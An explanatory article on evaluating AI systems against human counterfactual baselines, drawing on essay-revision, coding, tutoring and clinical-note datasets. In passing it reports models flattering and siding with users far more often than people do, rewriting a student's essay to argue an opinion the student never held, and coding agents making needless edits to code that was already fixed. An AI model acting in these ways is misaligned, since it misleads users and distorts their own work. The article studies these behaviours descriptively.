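# Comparing AI assistance with what a competent person would have done on the same input

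## What it means to compare an AI with what a person would have done

To compare an AI system with a human baseline, an evaluator gives it the same starting material that a person worked from without AI help, such as an essay to revise or a code change to review, and examines how the two responses differ. The person's response represents what a person would have done with the job. The method is most useful for work with no single right answer, which people increasingly give to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

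One example is a collection of student essays that predates ChatGPT, described in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). 86 people, most of them students recruited on two Pittsburgh campuses, read the same article about self-driving cars and wrote an opinion piece for or against them. A few days later, each received an expert's written comments on the draft and spent about an hour revising it. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (2021) includes a sample message from the project, in which the expert praises the writer for giving evidence for every claim, then points to an unclear stance, an uneven order of ideas and the lack of a rebuttal.

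One student's draft opens with a car crash in which friends on their way to a roommate's birthday party swerved into a tree on a "windy and slippery road". The draft then weighs the safety of self-driving cars against their benefits for disabled people and the environment. The student doesn't admit to being wary of them until the last paragraph, which gives as one reason that driving is calming and enjoyable. When revising, the student kept most of these sentences, added a thesis near the top that society should not popularise self-driving cars, and supported it with two new paragraphs, on inattention and on lost jobs. The student did not fix a grammatical error in the passage about fuel costs.

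Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three language models the first drafts and the experts' comments and asked for revisions. The birthday essay as revised by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini also has a clear thesis, but a different one. Its narrator supports developing the technology and wants "cautious, phased adoption", with testing requirements, public reporting of failures and licensing rules, none of which the student had mentioned. The pleasure of driving and the grammatical slip are both gone. The slippery road is now icy, and the crash has causes the student never gave, including impaired judgement and a lapse of attention.

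### The definition

Let x be the input, which here is the draft, the comments and the request to revise. A(x) is the AI's response to x. H(x), the *human counterfactual baseline*, is what a person did, or would have done, with x and no AI help. We study the difference between A(x) and H(x). Any measured difference is a *departure*, whether it is good or bad. Correcting the student's grammar and changing the student's mind are both departures.

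The comparison is informative because the AI and the person work from the same input. If an evaluator compared AI essays with human essays on other subjects, a difference in tone might come from the subjects. When both revise the same draft in response to the same comments, the topic and the quality of the draft can't explain a difference between the revisions.

The Pittsburgh student's revision is a record of what that student did. It becomes a counterfactual when we use it to estimate what someone who pastes a draft into a chatbot today would have written alone, which nobody will see. Abdulhai and colleagues use the term in this sense when they compare a model's edits with those a person would have made without access to one. The recorded revision is better evidence of what the chatbot user would have written when the two people and their circumstances are more alike.

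An evaluator could also try to generate the missing response. *Offloading Score* (2026) prompts a language model to write out the steps a person would have followed without AI. It checked these synthetic workflows against recorded human ones and found that, on average, they resembled human workflows for the same task more than human workflows for other tasks (p around one in a million). This is a fairly weak test, because a workflow can pass it by being about the right task while still differing from human practice in the ways an evaluator wants to detect. A response that a person really gave avoids this problem, but it is only one response.

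### Why the baseline is a distribution

If the student had revised on a different evening, the result would have been different. Another student with the same draft would probably have strayed further, having no memory of the crash and no stake in the opinion. H(x) is therefore a distribution over people and occasions, and the revision in the collection is a single draw from it. The choice of *reference human*, the person or group whose responses form the baseline, determines which people belong in the distribution. For an essay about the writer's own life, the natural choice is the writer, so only the occasion varies. For a code review, it might be any competent engineer on the team.

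For any numerical feature of a response, such as its length, the total variance equals the variance between different people's averages plus the average variance among one person's responses. Ten answers from one person reflect only the variance within that person, so they are a poor substitute for one answer from each of ten people.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely people's answers vary on nine AI benchmarks (standard test sets) that cover matters such as irony, moral permissibility and social reasoning. Each benchmark lists one correct label per item. The researchers drew 30 items from each and asked 117 people to rate the answer options from 0 to 100 and to say separately how confident they were. One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but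 participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22.

Participants also often reported high confidence in middling ratings, so these answers weren't just a sign of confusion. On some items, people clustered confidently at opposite ends of the scale, so the average rating represents neither group. Ying and colleagues also warn that people may give different answers because they read a badly worded question differently. In a baseline, that spread would reflect the wording more than the judgement under study.

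A single draw per input still supports some conclusions. Suppose f measures the share of a draft's words that a revision replaces. For one essay the evaluator observes f(a) − f(h), where a is one response from the AI (which may also answer differently each time) and h is one from a person. This can be written as

f(a) − f(h) = (average f for the AI on x − average f for people on x) + luck of the two draws.

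With one essay, an evaluator can't tell how much of the difference comes from the AI and how much from the luck of which human response was collected. With 86 essays by 86 writers, the luck tends to cancel. If the draws are independent, the standard error of the average difference is smaller than for a single essay by a factor of √86, or about nine. An evaluator with one human response per input can therefore show that a model replaces more words than people do on average, but not that its revision of the birthday essay lies outside the range of what people would have done with that essay. Showing that requires several human responses to the same input. The evaluator can then compare the AI's departure with the disagreement among those responses, called the *human spread*.

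### Three other ways to evaluate an AI

Evaluators more often use one of three other methods, and results from one are easy to mistake for results from another.

| Method | What the evaluator compares | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The AI's output and a fixed correct answer | Whether the output is right |
| Preference rating | Two outputs, in the opinion of a user or judge | Which output people like better |
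| Randomised trial of AI access | People allowed to use AI and people not allowed to | What access to AI does to people's results |
| Human counterfactual baseline | A(x) and H(x) for the same x | How the AI's action differs from a person's |

The birthday essay has no answer key. Reports on tasks that do have one often include a human baseline, but only as a score. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and 47 of the 49 give it as a number. That number measures how often people were right, but doesn't show what they did. If a model and a group of people both score 80 on 100 questions, they may have missed the same 20 questions or two separate sets of 20. In the second case, one is right and the other wrong on 40 of the 100 questions.

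A benchmark's answer key may differ from the answers people give. In the study by Ying and colleagues, participants' answers matched the benchmark labels 69.7% of the time on average. On the test of supportive language they matched 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model with a perfect score on that test would therefore differ from the participants more often than it matched them.

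Preference ratings have a different blind spot. A user who rates a reply usually hasn't seen what a person would have said instead. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, show how much this can hide. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users excessively. Across 11 models and several sets of questions about personal matters, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on whether the poster behaved badly, choosing only posts where the verdict went against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. (The human figure of 0% follows from how the researchers picked the posts. It records the community's verdict, and individual members may well have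 dissented.)

In separate experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with replies that did not take the user's side. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model behind them more and were more inclined to use it again. They did not seem to notice the slant, and Fortune (2026) reported that they judged the two kinds of reply about equally objective. After a live chat about a conflict from their own lives, those who had talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. A developer with only the ratings would have picked the sycophantic model. Only a comparison with human replies shows that leading models endorse people's conduct far more readily than other people do.

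A randomised trial comes closer to the human baseline, since one of its groups works without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines such a trial as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on some outcome. But people in the group with AI may ignore or rewrite what it gives them, so the result depends on both the AI's behaviour and their judgement. A model that mangles every draft could look harmless if the participants threw its suggestions away. Comparing A(x) with H(x) reveals the mangling but doesn't show how much of it would remain in the finished work.

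Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial of this kind alongside their comparison of revisions. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and allowed 55 of them to use a chatbot. Twelve of the 55 declined to use it for writing the essay. Heavy users judged their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the control group judged theirs, but they were just as satisfied with the result. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may have been people who would have written a different sort of essay anyway.

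A user's satisfaction is weak evidence that an assistant did what the user would have done. In the essay revisions, the models' versions were typically much further from the original text than the students' own second drafts. Satisfaction scores could not have shown this, because they don't measure how far the students would have gone alone.

### Description and standard

A human baseline can be used to describe how an AI behaves differently from people, or to judge whether the AI is good enough. The same data can serve both purposes, but judging the AI this way also requires a reason why the human response should be the target.

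The sycophancy study is descriptive. Its human replies came from top-voted Reddit answers and professional advice columnists. In a footnote to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they do not mean to define ideal behaviour for a model and that these replies probably reflect prevailing American norms. The 49% figure measures how models differ from those particular people. Concluding that the models should affirm less requires a further reason, such as the experimental evidence of harm.

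*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, uses industry experts' work as the standard for judging models' work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) shows how the scoring works in an adaptation of this method. For each task, such as preparing the accounts of a concert tour, a judge (here another AI model) compares the expert's file with the AI's without knowing which is which, then picks one or declares a tie. The AI scores 1 for a win or a tie and 0 for a loss, and its average score over all tasks is its success rate. The expert's work serves as a pass mark, and the score doesn't reflect how similar the two files are, so two very different spreadsheets can tie.

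Abdulhai and colleagues propose a stricter standard, arguing that a writing assistant's true objective should be to produce text similar to what the person would have written with the time and effort to do it. Ying and colleagues draw a related distinction between two properties that a system can have independently: being "human-level", which means performing as well as people, and being "human-like", which means resembling people in patterns of answers, errors and uncertainty.

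The birthday essay shows that the two standards can give very different results. gpt-5-mini's revision does badly on likeness because it argues for a position the student did not take. It might still do well on quality, since the gain it would have to match is fairly small. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* reports groups whose average essay scores started at around 23 or 24 points and rose by between 0.5 and 1.8 points when students revised from the expert's comments. A model could match that gain with an essay whose opinion the student doesn't hold. Whether this makes the revision a bad one depends on what the student wanted from it and on whether a person's own revision is the right target, which is disputed.

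## Choosing the person, the input and the action to compare

Outside personal writing, it is rarely obvious which person to compare the AI with. A newcomer to a software project, an engineer who works on it daily and the best reviewer in the company would each review the same code change differently, and an AI may do better than one of them and worse than another. The evaluator must also decide what the person and the AI know when they start, what instructions they get and which part of their behaviour to compare.

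### Which person

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with the general public in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They want to track progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of thinking. Their tests would cover ten areas, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The baseline would come from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. They want a wide sample to capture the range of human ability, and they require this schooling because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal education. An AI's result in each area would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

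Comparing a system with a sample of adults suits questions about general ability, such as whether it reasons better than most adults. It is a poor fit for a particular job, because most of the sample will never have done that job. A software team learns almost nothing from hearing that an AI reviews code better than 90% of adults, since most adults can't review code. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't replace evaluations of a system in the work it will do.

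In the human counterfactual baseline, the reference human for a particular job is whoever would have done it without AI. If an AI tutor replaces student volunteers, the reference human is a student volunteer, even though an expert might have taught better. Comparing the AI with an expert is still useful, but it measures how far the AI is from good practice, not the effect of replacing the volunteer.

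Novices' scores can also serve as a minimum for comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives an invented example in which science undergraduates average 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower clearly lacks expert-level skill, while one that scores higher would need further tests.

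Beating a typical person is easy when people disagree a lot. *TasteBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict people's judgements of food, measured how often each of 627 consumers ranked two products in the same order as the average of the other tasters. The median taster did so 65% of the time, and the best model scored 66.1% on comparable pairs. On a larger set of pairs, though, the model was only about as accurate as the average of two tasters' ratings, and well below the paper's estimated ceiling of 82.5%.

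At the demanding end, an evaluator can take the best of several expert attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this for eight problems in AI research. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and kept the best attempt as the baseline. Some invented scores show how far this can raise the bar:

| Task | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 68 | 60 | 68 |
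| B | 71 | 59 | 65 | 71 |
| C | 40 | 64 | 52 | 64 |
| D | 66 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Average | 57.25 | 62.75 | 60 | 67.25 |

An AI that averages 64 on these tasks is 4 points above the mean baseline and 3.25 below the best-of-two baseline. The better of two scores exceeds their mean by half the gap between them, so using the better score raises the baseline most where experts differ most. A baseline that uses the best score also rises with the number of attempts. If scores are normally distributed, the best of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54 above. A task that ten people attempted therefore has a baseline that is harder to beat than a task that two attempted, even if all twelve are equally skilled.

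Using the best human attempt as the comparison makes sense when the aim is to show that an AI outperforms strong human work. Jaffe and Sherburn average a model's six runs on each problem but keep only the best human attempt, which favours the humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still came out ahead, needing less than half as much computing time as the expert baseline to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). But the best attempt overestimates what would have been achieved without AI, unless the employer would have commissioned several attempts and kept the best one.

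The choice of person can reverse whether the AI comes out ahead. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and language models judged whether uses of the word "they" were singular or plural. One person scored highest, followed by several models that all outscored the other 72 people. The top score among 73 people is also partly luck, especially as each person annotated only part of the dataset.

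### What each side knows

*Information parity* means that the person and the AI had the same facts, instructions and tools when they acted. It can fail even when both have the same document. The student who revised the birthday essay remembered the crash, while gpt-5-mini had only the draft and the comments. A doctor may have known a patient for years, and a code reviewer may remember why the team rejected the same idea before. Sometimes the AI has the advantage, as when it writes a medical note from a full transcript and the doctor writes one from memory.

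In software, this background can matter a great deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared outside contractors with a repository's maintainers on five recent issues (bug reports or change requests) from an internal code repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to resolve them. Lack of skill is probably not the main reason, because the people METR hires for such comparisons are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

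An evaluator can make the comparison fair by limiting the person to the context the AI has. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and generally gives its contractors the same instructions and tools as the AI. The reference human is then a newcomer, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need far less time. The alternative is to give the AI more context, such as earlier messages and the project's history. This keeps the experienced person as the reference, but much of what that person knows is not written down.

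Old records can hide the problem, because they often lack the same information that the AI lacks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks from the history of real software projects. The model gets a description of a change that developers once made and writes its own version, which must pass tests it hasn't seen. The pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then screened the tasks and reviewed the suspicious ones in two ways. AI agents found 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and software engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

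The developers wrote these issues and code changes for each other, often during long discussions between maintainers and contributors. As a result, some task descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce, and some tests require details of the original solution that the description never mentions. OpenAI also found misleading descriptions, and tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. If the developers agreed on a requirement in conversation and the model never received it, the model's code will differ from theirs, but that difference isn't evidence about the model's judgement.

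A record may also contain the person's final version, while the AI gets only one try. METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes alongside 47 human ones that projects had accepted, without telling them which were which. METR cautions that this does not compare AI with humans under equal conditions, since human developers usually revise their work in response to feedback. The AI had only the issue to work from. A fairer comparison would use the developer's first submission, or give the AI the comments the developer received and another attempt.

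Parity also includes tools and time. In TasteVal, the experts and the models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code for both, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell it whether it was working for a person or a model. Both sides had 40 hours on a graphics processor and 120 hours overall, and the experts could not use AI for their part of the work. A run by Opus 5.5 still cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so an evaluator who matched spending instead of hours might have found a larger lead for the model.

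### Matching the instructions

For their comparison with the Pittsburgh students' revisions, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the language models five kinds of request, based on how people in their own trial had used a chatbot: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete an unfinished essay, or expand on the essay's ideas.

These requests are realistic, but they don't all match the students' assignment. Nobody asked the students to expand their essays. If a model does so on request, the extra length shows that it followed the instruction, and comparing its revisions with the students' would be misleading. A mismatch matters less when it makes the finding less likely. If a model told to correct only the grammar changes an essay's meaning more than a student who was free to rewrite it, the instructions can't explain the difference.

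A person and an AI given the same wording may not get the same instruction, because people bring unspoken conventions to a task. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of people, pairs of AI systems and mixed pairs, in which the partners had to make clear to each other what they were referring to. The AI's prompt repeated the rules given to the human participants and added habits that people usually follow without being asked, such as being concise and taking turns. This makes the comparison fairer, but the experiment can't show whether the AI would have followed those habits without being told.

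Prompt wording can also shift results for no good reason. In *TREAT* (2025), a set of tests for AI coding models, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower at detecting security vulnerabilities with one prompt than with another. Code review results also fluctuated, and the researchers averaged over several prompts. Averaging is sensible for ranking models, but when comparing a model with a person, it is better to report each prompt separately, because a user sends only one and the average of a light edit and a full rewrite doesn't accurately describe either result.

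### Which action

The most obvious thing to compare is the finished product, such as the revised essay or the new code. This is what the user receives, and comparing it allows for different routes to the same result, but it combines many decisions into a single comparison. An evaluator can be more specific by comparing types of action. For example, a tutor might ask a question, give a hint or state the answer, and the evaluator can compare how often people and AI systems do each, even when the wording of their replies differs. But someone has to define the categories, and a useless hint counts the same as a good one.

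An evaluator can also compare decisions about whether to act at all. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 200 bug reports along with code that already contained the developers' fixes. The agents should have left the code alone, but they made needless changes in 35 to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

The instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 60.5% of cases when it received only the bug report, 36.5% when the prompt told it to edit the code, and 47.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first. When the prompt added that the model could leave the code unchanged if there was nothing to fix, the figure rose to 88.5%. But on 150 other tasks, where an earlier fix had failed and the code still needed work, the same permission increased how often the model wrongly left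 it unchanged from 77.3% to 93.6%.

None of these figures has a matching figure for human developers. Gloaguen and colleagues knew the right answer because they had applied the fix, but they did not measure how often a developer given the same outdated report would have changed the code anyway. Collections of accepted code changes can't supply that figure, because they leave out every report that a developer closed without changing anything. An evaluator comparing decisions about whether to act therefore also needs records of cases where people did nothing.

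The AI also needs the same options as the person. An engineer who lacks permission to edit a file, for example, can ask a colleague for access. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested coding agents on obstacles like this one, and 34.0% of the runs used all their allowed steps. After the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for its use, the share fell to 6.7%. If agents without the tool had been compared with engineers, much of the agents' persistence would have come from the test's design.

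### After the first different action

Suppose a student claims that 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8. A human tutor asks where the 8 came from, and an AI tutor states the rule for adding fractions. The human tutor is then responding to a student who has explained a mistake, and the AI to one who has just read a rule. Any difference between the tutors' second messages could come from the tutors or from the student's different replies.

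The AI and the person have the same input only until their actions differ. If the AI chose the same action as the person 90% of the time at each step, they would share a history after ten steps in only about 35% of interactions (0.9¹⁰).

The cleanest remedy is a single-turn comparison. The evaluator picks one moment, gives the AI everything that happened before it, and compares only the AI's next action with the person's. This keeps the input the same, but the evaluator never learns whether an odd opening question would have proved useful three turns later.

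Replay applies this method at many points in one record. At each step, the evaluator puts the AI where the person was and asks for its next action. The AI's mistakes therefore don't affect later steps, and it benefits from the person's good decisions. It may also face situations that its own actions would never have led to. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), which deals with AI agents that operate phones, offers a partial fix. As long as the agent's action exactly matches the recorded one, the test adds the agent's own reasoning to the history for later steps. After a mismatch, the test uses the record instead.

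Robotics researchers have long faced these limits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that logged demonstrations can't capture how a robot's actions change its surroundings or how its errors build up. Agreement with the demonstration at each step can also be a poor guide to success when several actions are valid, such as picking up a cup from either side. Logged data can still be informative with the right measure. For 15 models whose real success rates ranged from 17 to 91%, one score calculated from logged data ranked them almost in order of success, with a rank correlation of 0.94, while another had a correlation of only 0.48.

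An evaluator can sometimes revise the record of a person's later steps to fit what the assistant did. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tests assistants that suggest a user's next edit. When the simulated user accepts a suggestion, the program deletes any later human steps that the suggestion has made unnecessary, adds steps to undo its errors and checks that the spreadsheet still ends up as it originally did. This is more reliable than rewriting the rest of a student's answers would be, because the effects of an edit are exact and the program can compare the result with the original final spreadsheet.

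In a whole-task comparison, the person and the AI each work through the entire task, and the evaluator compares the outcomes. The two can take completely different paths, and the outcomes reflect both accumulated mistakes and recoveries from them. The comparison doesn't show which decision mattered, and it requires an environment that can respond to both the person and the AI. TasteVal had such an environment, because the coding system would run whatever experiments the expert or the model proposed. A student in a recorded session can't answer an AI tutor's new question, so the evaluator would need a live or simulated student. For recorded conversations, a single-turn comparison is usually the safest choice, perhaps at several points in each conversation.

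### What to report

Published reports often leave out these choices. Of the 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit, only one states a time limit for participants and only one gives their screen resolution, although all the benchmarks involve images. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, but its items on human baselines apply to most tasks.

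| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the evaluator recruited them, with any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluator motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question |
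| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Details that support the reason, and the main uncertainties of the alternative |

The report on the AI model has to include all of this, even if someone else collected the baseline and published the details elsewhere. It is acceptable to have no baseline if, for example, collecting one would be prohibitively expensive, there are legal obstacles, or earlier models already far outperform experts on the task.

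STREAM is mainly about scores. A report that compares actions also needs to include the exact instructions each side received and any relevant knowledge that only one side had. It should state whether the human response was a first attempt or a revision, and whether each side was allowed to do nothing or ask for help. For a longer interaction, readers need to know where the comparison begins and whether the AI continued from its own history or the person's.

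## Building the dataset from records made before language models

Human responses are easiest to trust when people gave them before an AI could have written them. A *pre-LLM corpus* is a collection of human work that predates the common use of large language models in that field. Software projects, tutoring companies and hospitals keep many such records, so an evaluator doesn't have to pay anyone to redo the work. But people rarely made these records for comparison, so the evaluator has to work out what information each person had, when they responded and what software they used.

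### What a usable record holds

A record needs at least the input as it stood when the person began, any instructions or feedback they had, what they did, and the date. The date helps the evaluator judge whether an AI could have contributed to the response and whether a particular model could have seen it in training. Records with several people's responses to the same input are rarer and more valuable, because they let the evaluator measure how much people's responses vary.

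The Pittsburgh essay collection comes close to this. For each of the 86 writers, Kashefi and colleagues provide three drafts, the expert's comments on the first draft, a score for every draft and questionnaires about the writer. But no draft has more than one reviser, and only the changes between the first and second drafts show how people revise without a revision tool, because students wrote the third draft in a computer lab with such a tool open. For 66 of them, the tool labelled the changes they had already made.

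Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, built a dataset called Bridge from online maths tutoring of American children in first to fifth grade. Each of its 700 examples contains the lesson topic, the last five messages up to a student's mistake, the reply that a novice tutor sent, and two replies that experienced teachers wrote later for the same moment. An evaluator can therefore compare an AI's reply with either a novice's or an expert's. But the expert replies are more considered than a tutor's usually are, because the teachers had no child waiting for an answer and first had to identify the type of error, choose a strategy and give their reason for choosing it.

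### Restoring the input

For an essay, restoring the input means giving the AI the first draft, the expert's comments, the assignment and the article the students had read. The evaluator has to leave out everything that came later.

For code, the evaluator needs to give the AI an earlier version of the project. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each pairing a bug report or request with the code change that developers made in response. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model gets the original text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix. An evaluator using this method should also delete the project's later history, or an AI agent might look up the answer. For code review, the right version is the one the reviewer commented on. By the time a project accepts a change, the author has often fixed the problems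 the reviewer raised, so an AI that sees only the final version will seem to have missed them.

The request must also match the human response. Like SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified has some incomplete descriptions. In one task, developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three reported problems in a single change, but the description covers only one. If a model fixes everything in the description, its work will still look incomplete compared with the developers' change.

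Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used replay for conversations in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They gave a model the real conversation up to each of the expert's turns, with a brief instruction about its role, and had it write that turn.

*The Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus* (Caines, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the sources, a set of 102 online English lessons. The set contains each student message both as the student typed it and with the grammar corrected. One student, talking about physical exercise, wrote "I did the exercise this morning", which the corrected version changes to "some exercise". An AI that received the corrected text would have no mistake to respond to. The order of messages can also mislead, because people in a chat sometimes answer a message from several lines earlier. Caines and colleagues marked these cases.

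The teachers also knew things that a single transcript doesn't contain. They had a list of each student's preferred topics, and students took about 12 lessons on average, so a teacher often remembered earlier ones. An evaluator can give the AI some of this knowledge by including the previous transcripts. That isn't possible with Bridge, because the dataset has only the last few messages of a session. The novice tutor had seen the whole session and could use a whiteboard.

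### Choosing the cutoff date

As a rule, the cutoff for the records should come before the first widely used tool that could have produced the kind of response the evaluator is studying. For some tasks, that is earlier than ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would otherwise be a convenient cutoff. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, had a limited preview in June 2021 and a general release a year later, so a baseline for writing code should end by mid-2021. Review comments from early 2022 are safer, because Copilot did not review code at that time, although it may have written some of the code under review.

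Writers had help from software even earlier. *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* mentions Grammarly, which corrects grammar and fluency, and a tool from the testing company ETS that comments on an essay's coherence and persuasiveness. The Pittsburgh students wrote their first two drafts at home, where they could have used either one, so the drafts may not show how well people correct grammar unaided. This matters less if the AI's users would otherwise have used Grammarly, because human work with Grammarly is then the right comparison.

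The dates that papers give for their data also need checking. Abdulhai and colleagues say the students wrote their essays in 2021. But a study of the same 86 writers appeared at a conference in May of that year, and one essay describes as recent the death of an Arizona woman hit by a self-driving Uber in March 2018. At least some of the essays were probably written before 2021. ChatGPT couldn't have written them in either case, but a similar error in a dataset from 2022 or 2023 could affect whether ChatGPT might have been used.

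In medical notes, copying is a bigger problem than early AI. Doctors using electronic records often paste text from earlier notes and insert templates. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed all 104 million notes that staff at the Penn Medicine health system wrote from 2015 to 2020. It counted a word as a duplicate if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

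*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because the hospital's software logs the source of each character in a note. The study covered 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. In notes by residents (doctors still in specialist training), 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the doctor typed or dictated only 16%. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 of these notes with sources such as medication records and scan reports, and found errors in 86% of the notes. An AI that recorded the same details correctly would rightly differ from the human baseline.

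The amount of copying varies by type of note. In MIMIC, a widely used collection of intensive-care records, *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) estimates that one type of nursing report is 0.12% redundant, while residents' admission notes are 97 to 98% redundant. An evaluator can choose notes about single events, such as operations and phone calls, which tend to contain less duplication. The evaluator can also compare only the text the doctor typed or dictated, but this discards some of the doctor's choices. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a reasonable way to keep important information visible in a badly designed system.

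### Candidate collections

Tutoring datasets need an extra check, because in several of them a language model plays the student or the tutor. *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) paired human teachers with a student played by an OpenAI model. The student's mistake on each maths problem was the most common wrong answer from 50 attempts by ChatGPT. The teachers wrote the replies themselves and found most of the mistakes plausible for a sixth-grader. However, they were responding to a simulated child, and they had to select a type of teaching move before writing each reply.

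*PIVOT* (2026) uses MathDial and two other datasets in which one side of the conversation is an AI. In ConvoLearn, teachers talk to simulated students, and in StudyChat, real students talk to a chatbot. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses real students' conversations from two learning platforms, but the tutors are human on Eedi and an AI on Khan Academy. Combining datasets can hide such differences. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analyses 296 dialogues, some with MathDial's simulated students and some with Bridge's real ones, and only 76 of the dialogues have a novice tutor's reply.

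Other collections have people on both sides. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses 1,911 chats from Eedi between middle-school students and trained tutors. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) released 4,654 maths transcripts from UPchieve, a charity that offers free online tutoring to low-income American students. *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) covers 1,660 primary-school maths lessons from long before ChatGPT, but these were taught to whole classes. *Towards Actionable Pedagogical Feedback* (2025) uses 121 video tutoring sessions from 2022. A tutor who has to answer a student aloud has little chance to consult a chatbot, so spoken sessions from around that time are less likely than written ones to include AI help.

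| Corpus | Type of work | Date of the work | Size | Access | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgRewrite V.2 | Essay revision | By May 2021 | 258 drafts by 86 writers | GNU General Public License, on request by form | A second reviser for each draft; more than one topic |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code changes | 2023 or earlier | 500 tasks | Public | Reviewers' comments |
| Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus | English tutoring | 2020 or earlier | 102 lessons, 8 students | Free for research, on request by form | More than two teachers |
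| Bridge | Maths tutoring | 2023 or earlier | 700 excerpts | Public | The full session and the whiteboard |
| Eedi dialogues | Maths tutoring | 2025 or earlier | 1,911 chats | Public | A second tutor's reply to the same student |
| MTM, first release | Maths tutoring | Not stated | 4,654 transcripts | Open, with access controls | Session dates, whiteboard and voice |
| NCTE | Maths teaching | 2010–2013 | 1,660 lessons | Public | One-to-one tutoring |
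| MathDial | Maths tutoring | 2023 | 2,861 dialogues | Public | Real students |
| Penn Medicine notes | Medical notes | 2015–2020 | 104 million notes | Private hospital records | The consultation itself |
| Intensive-care notes | Medical notes | 2017–2022 | 60,127 notes | Private hospital records | The consultation itself |

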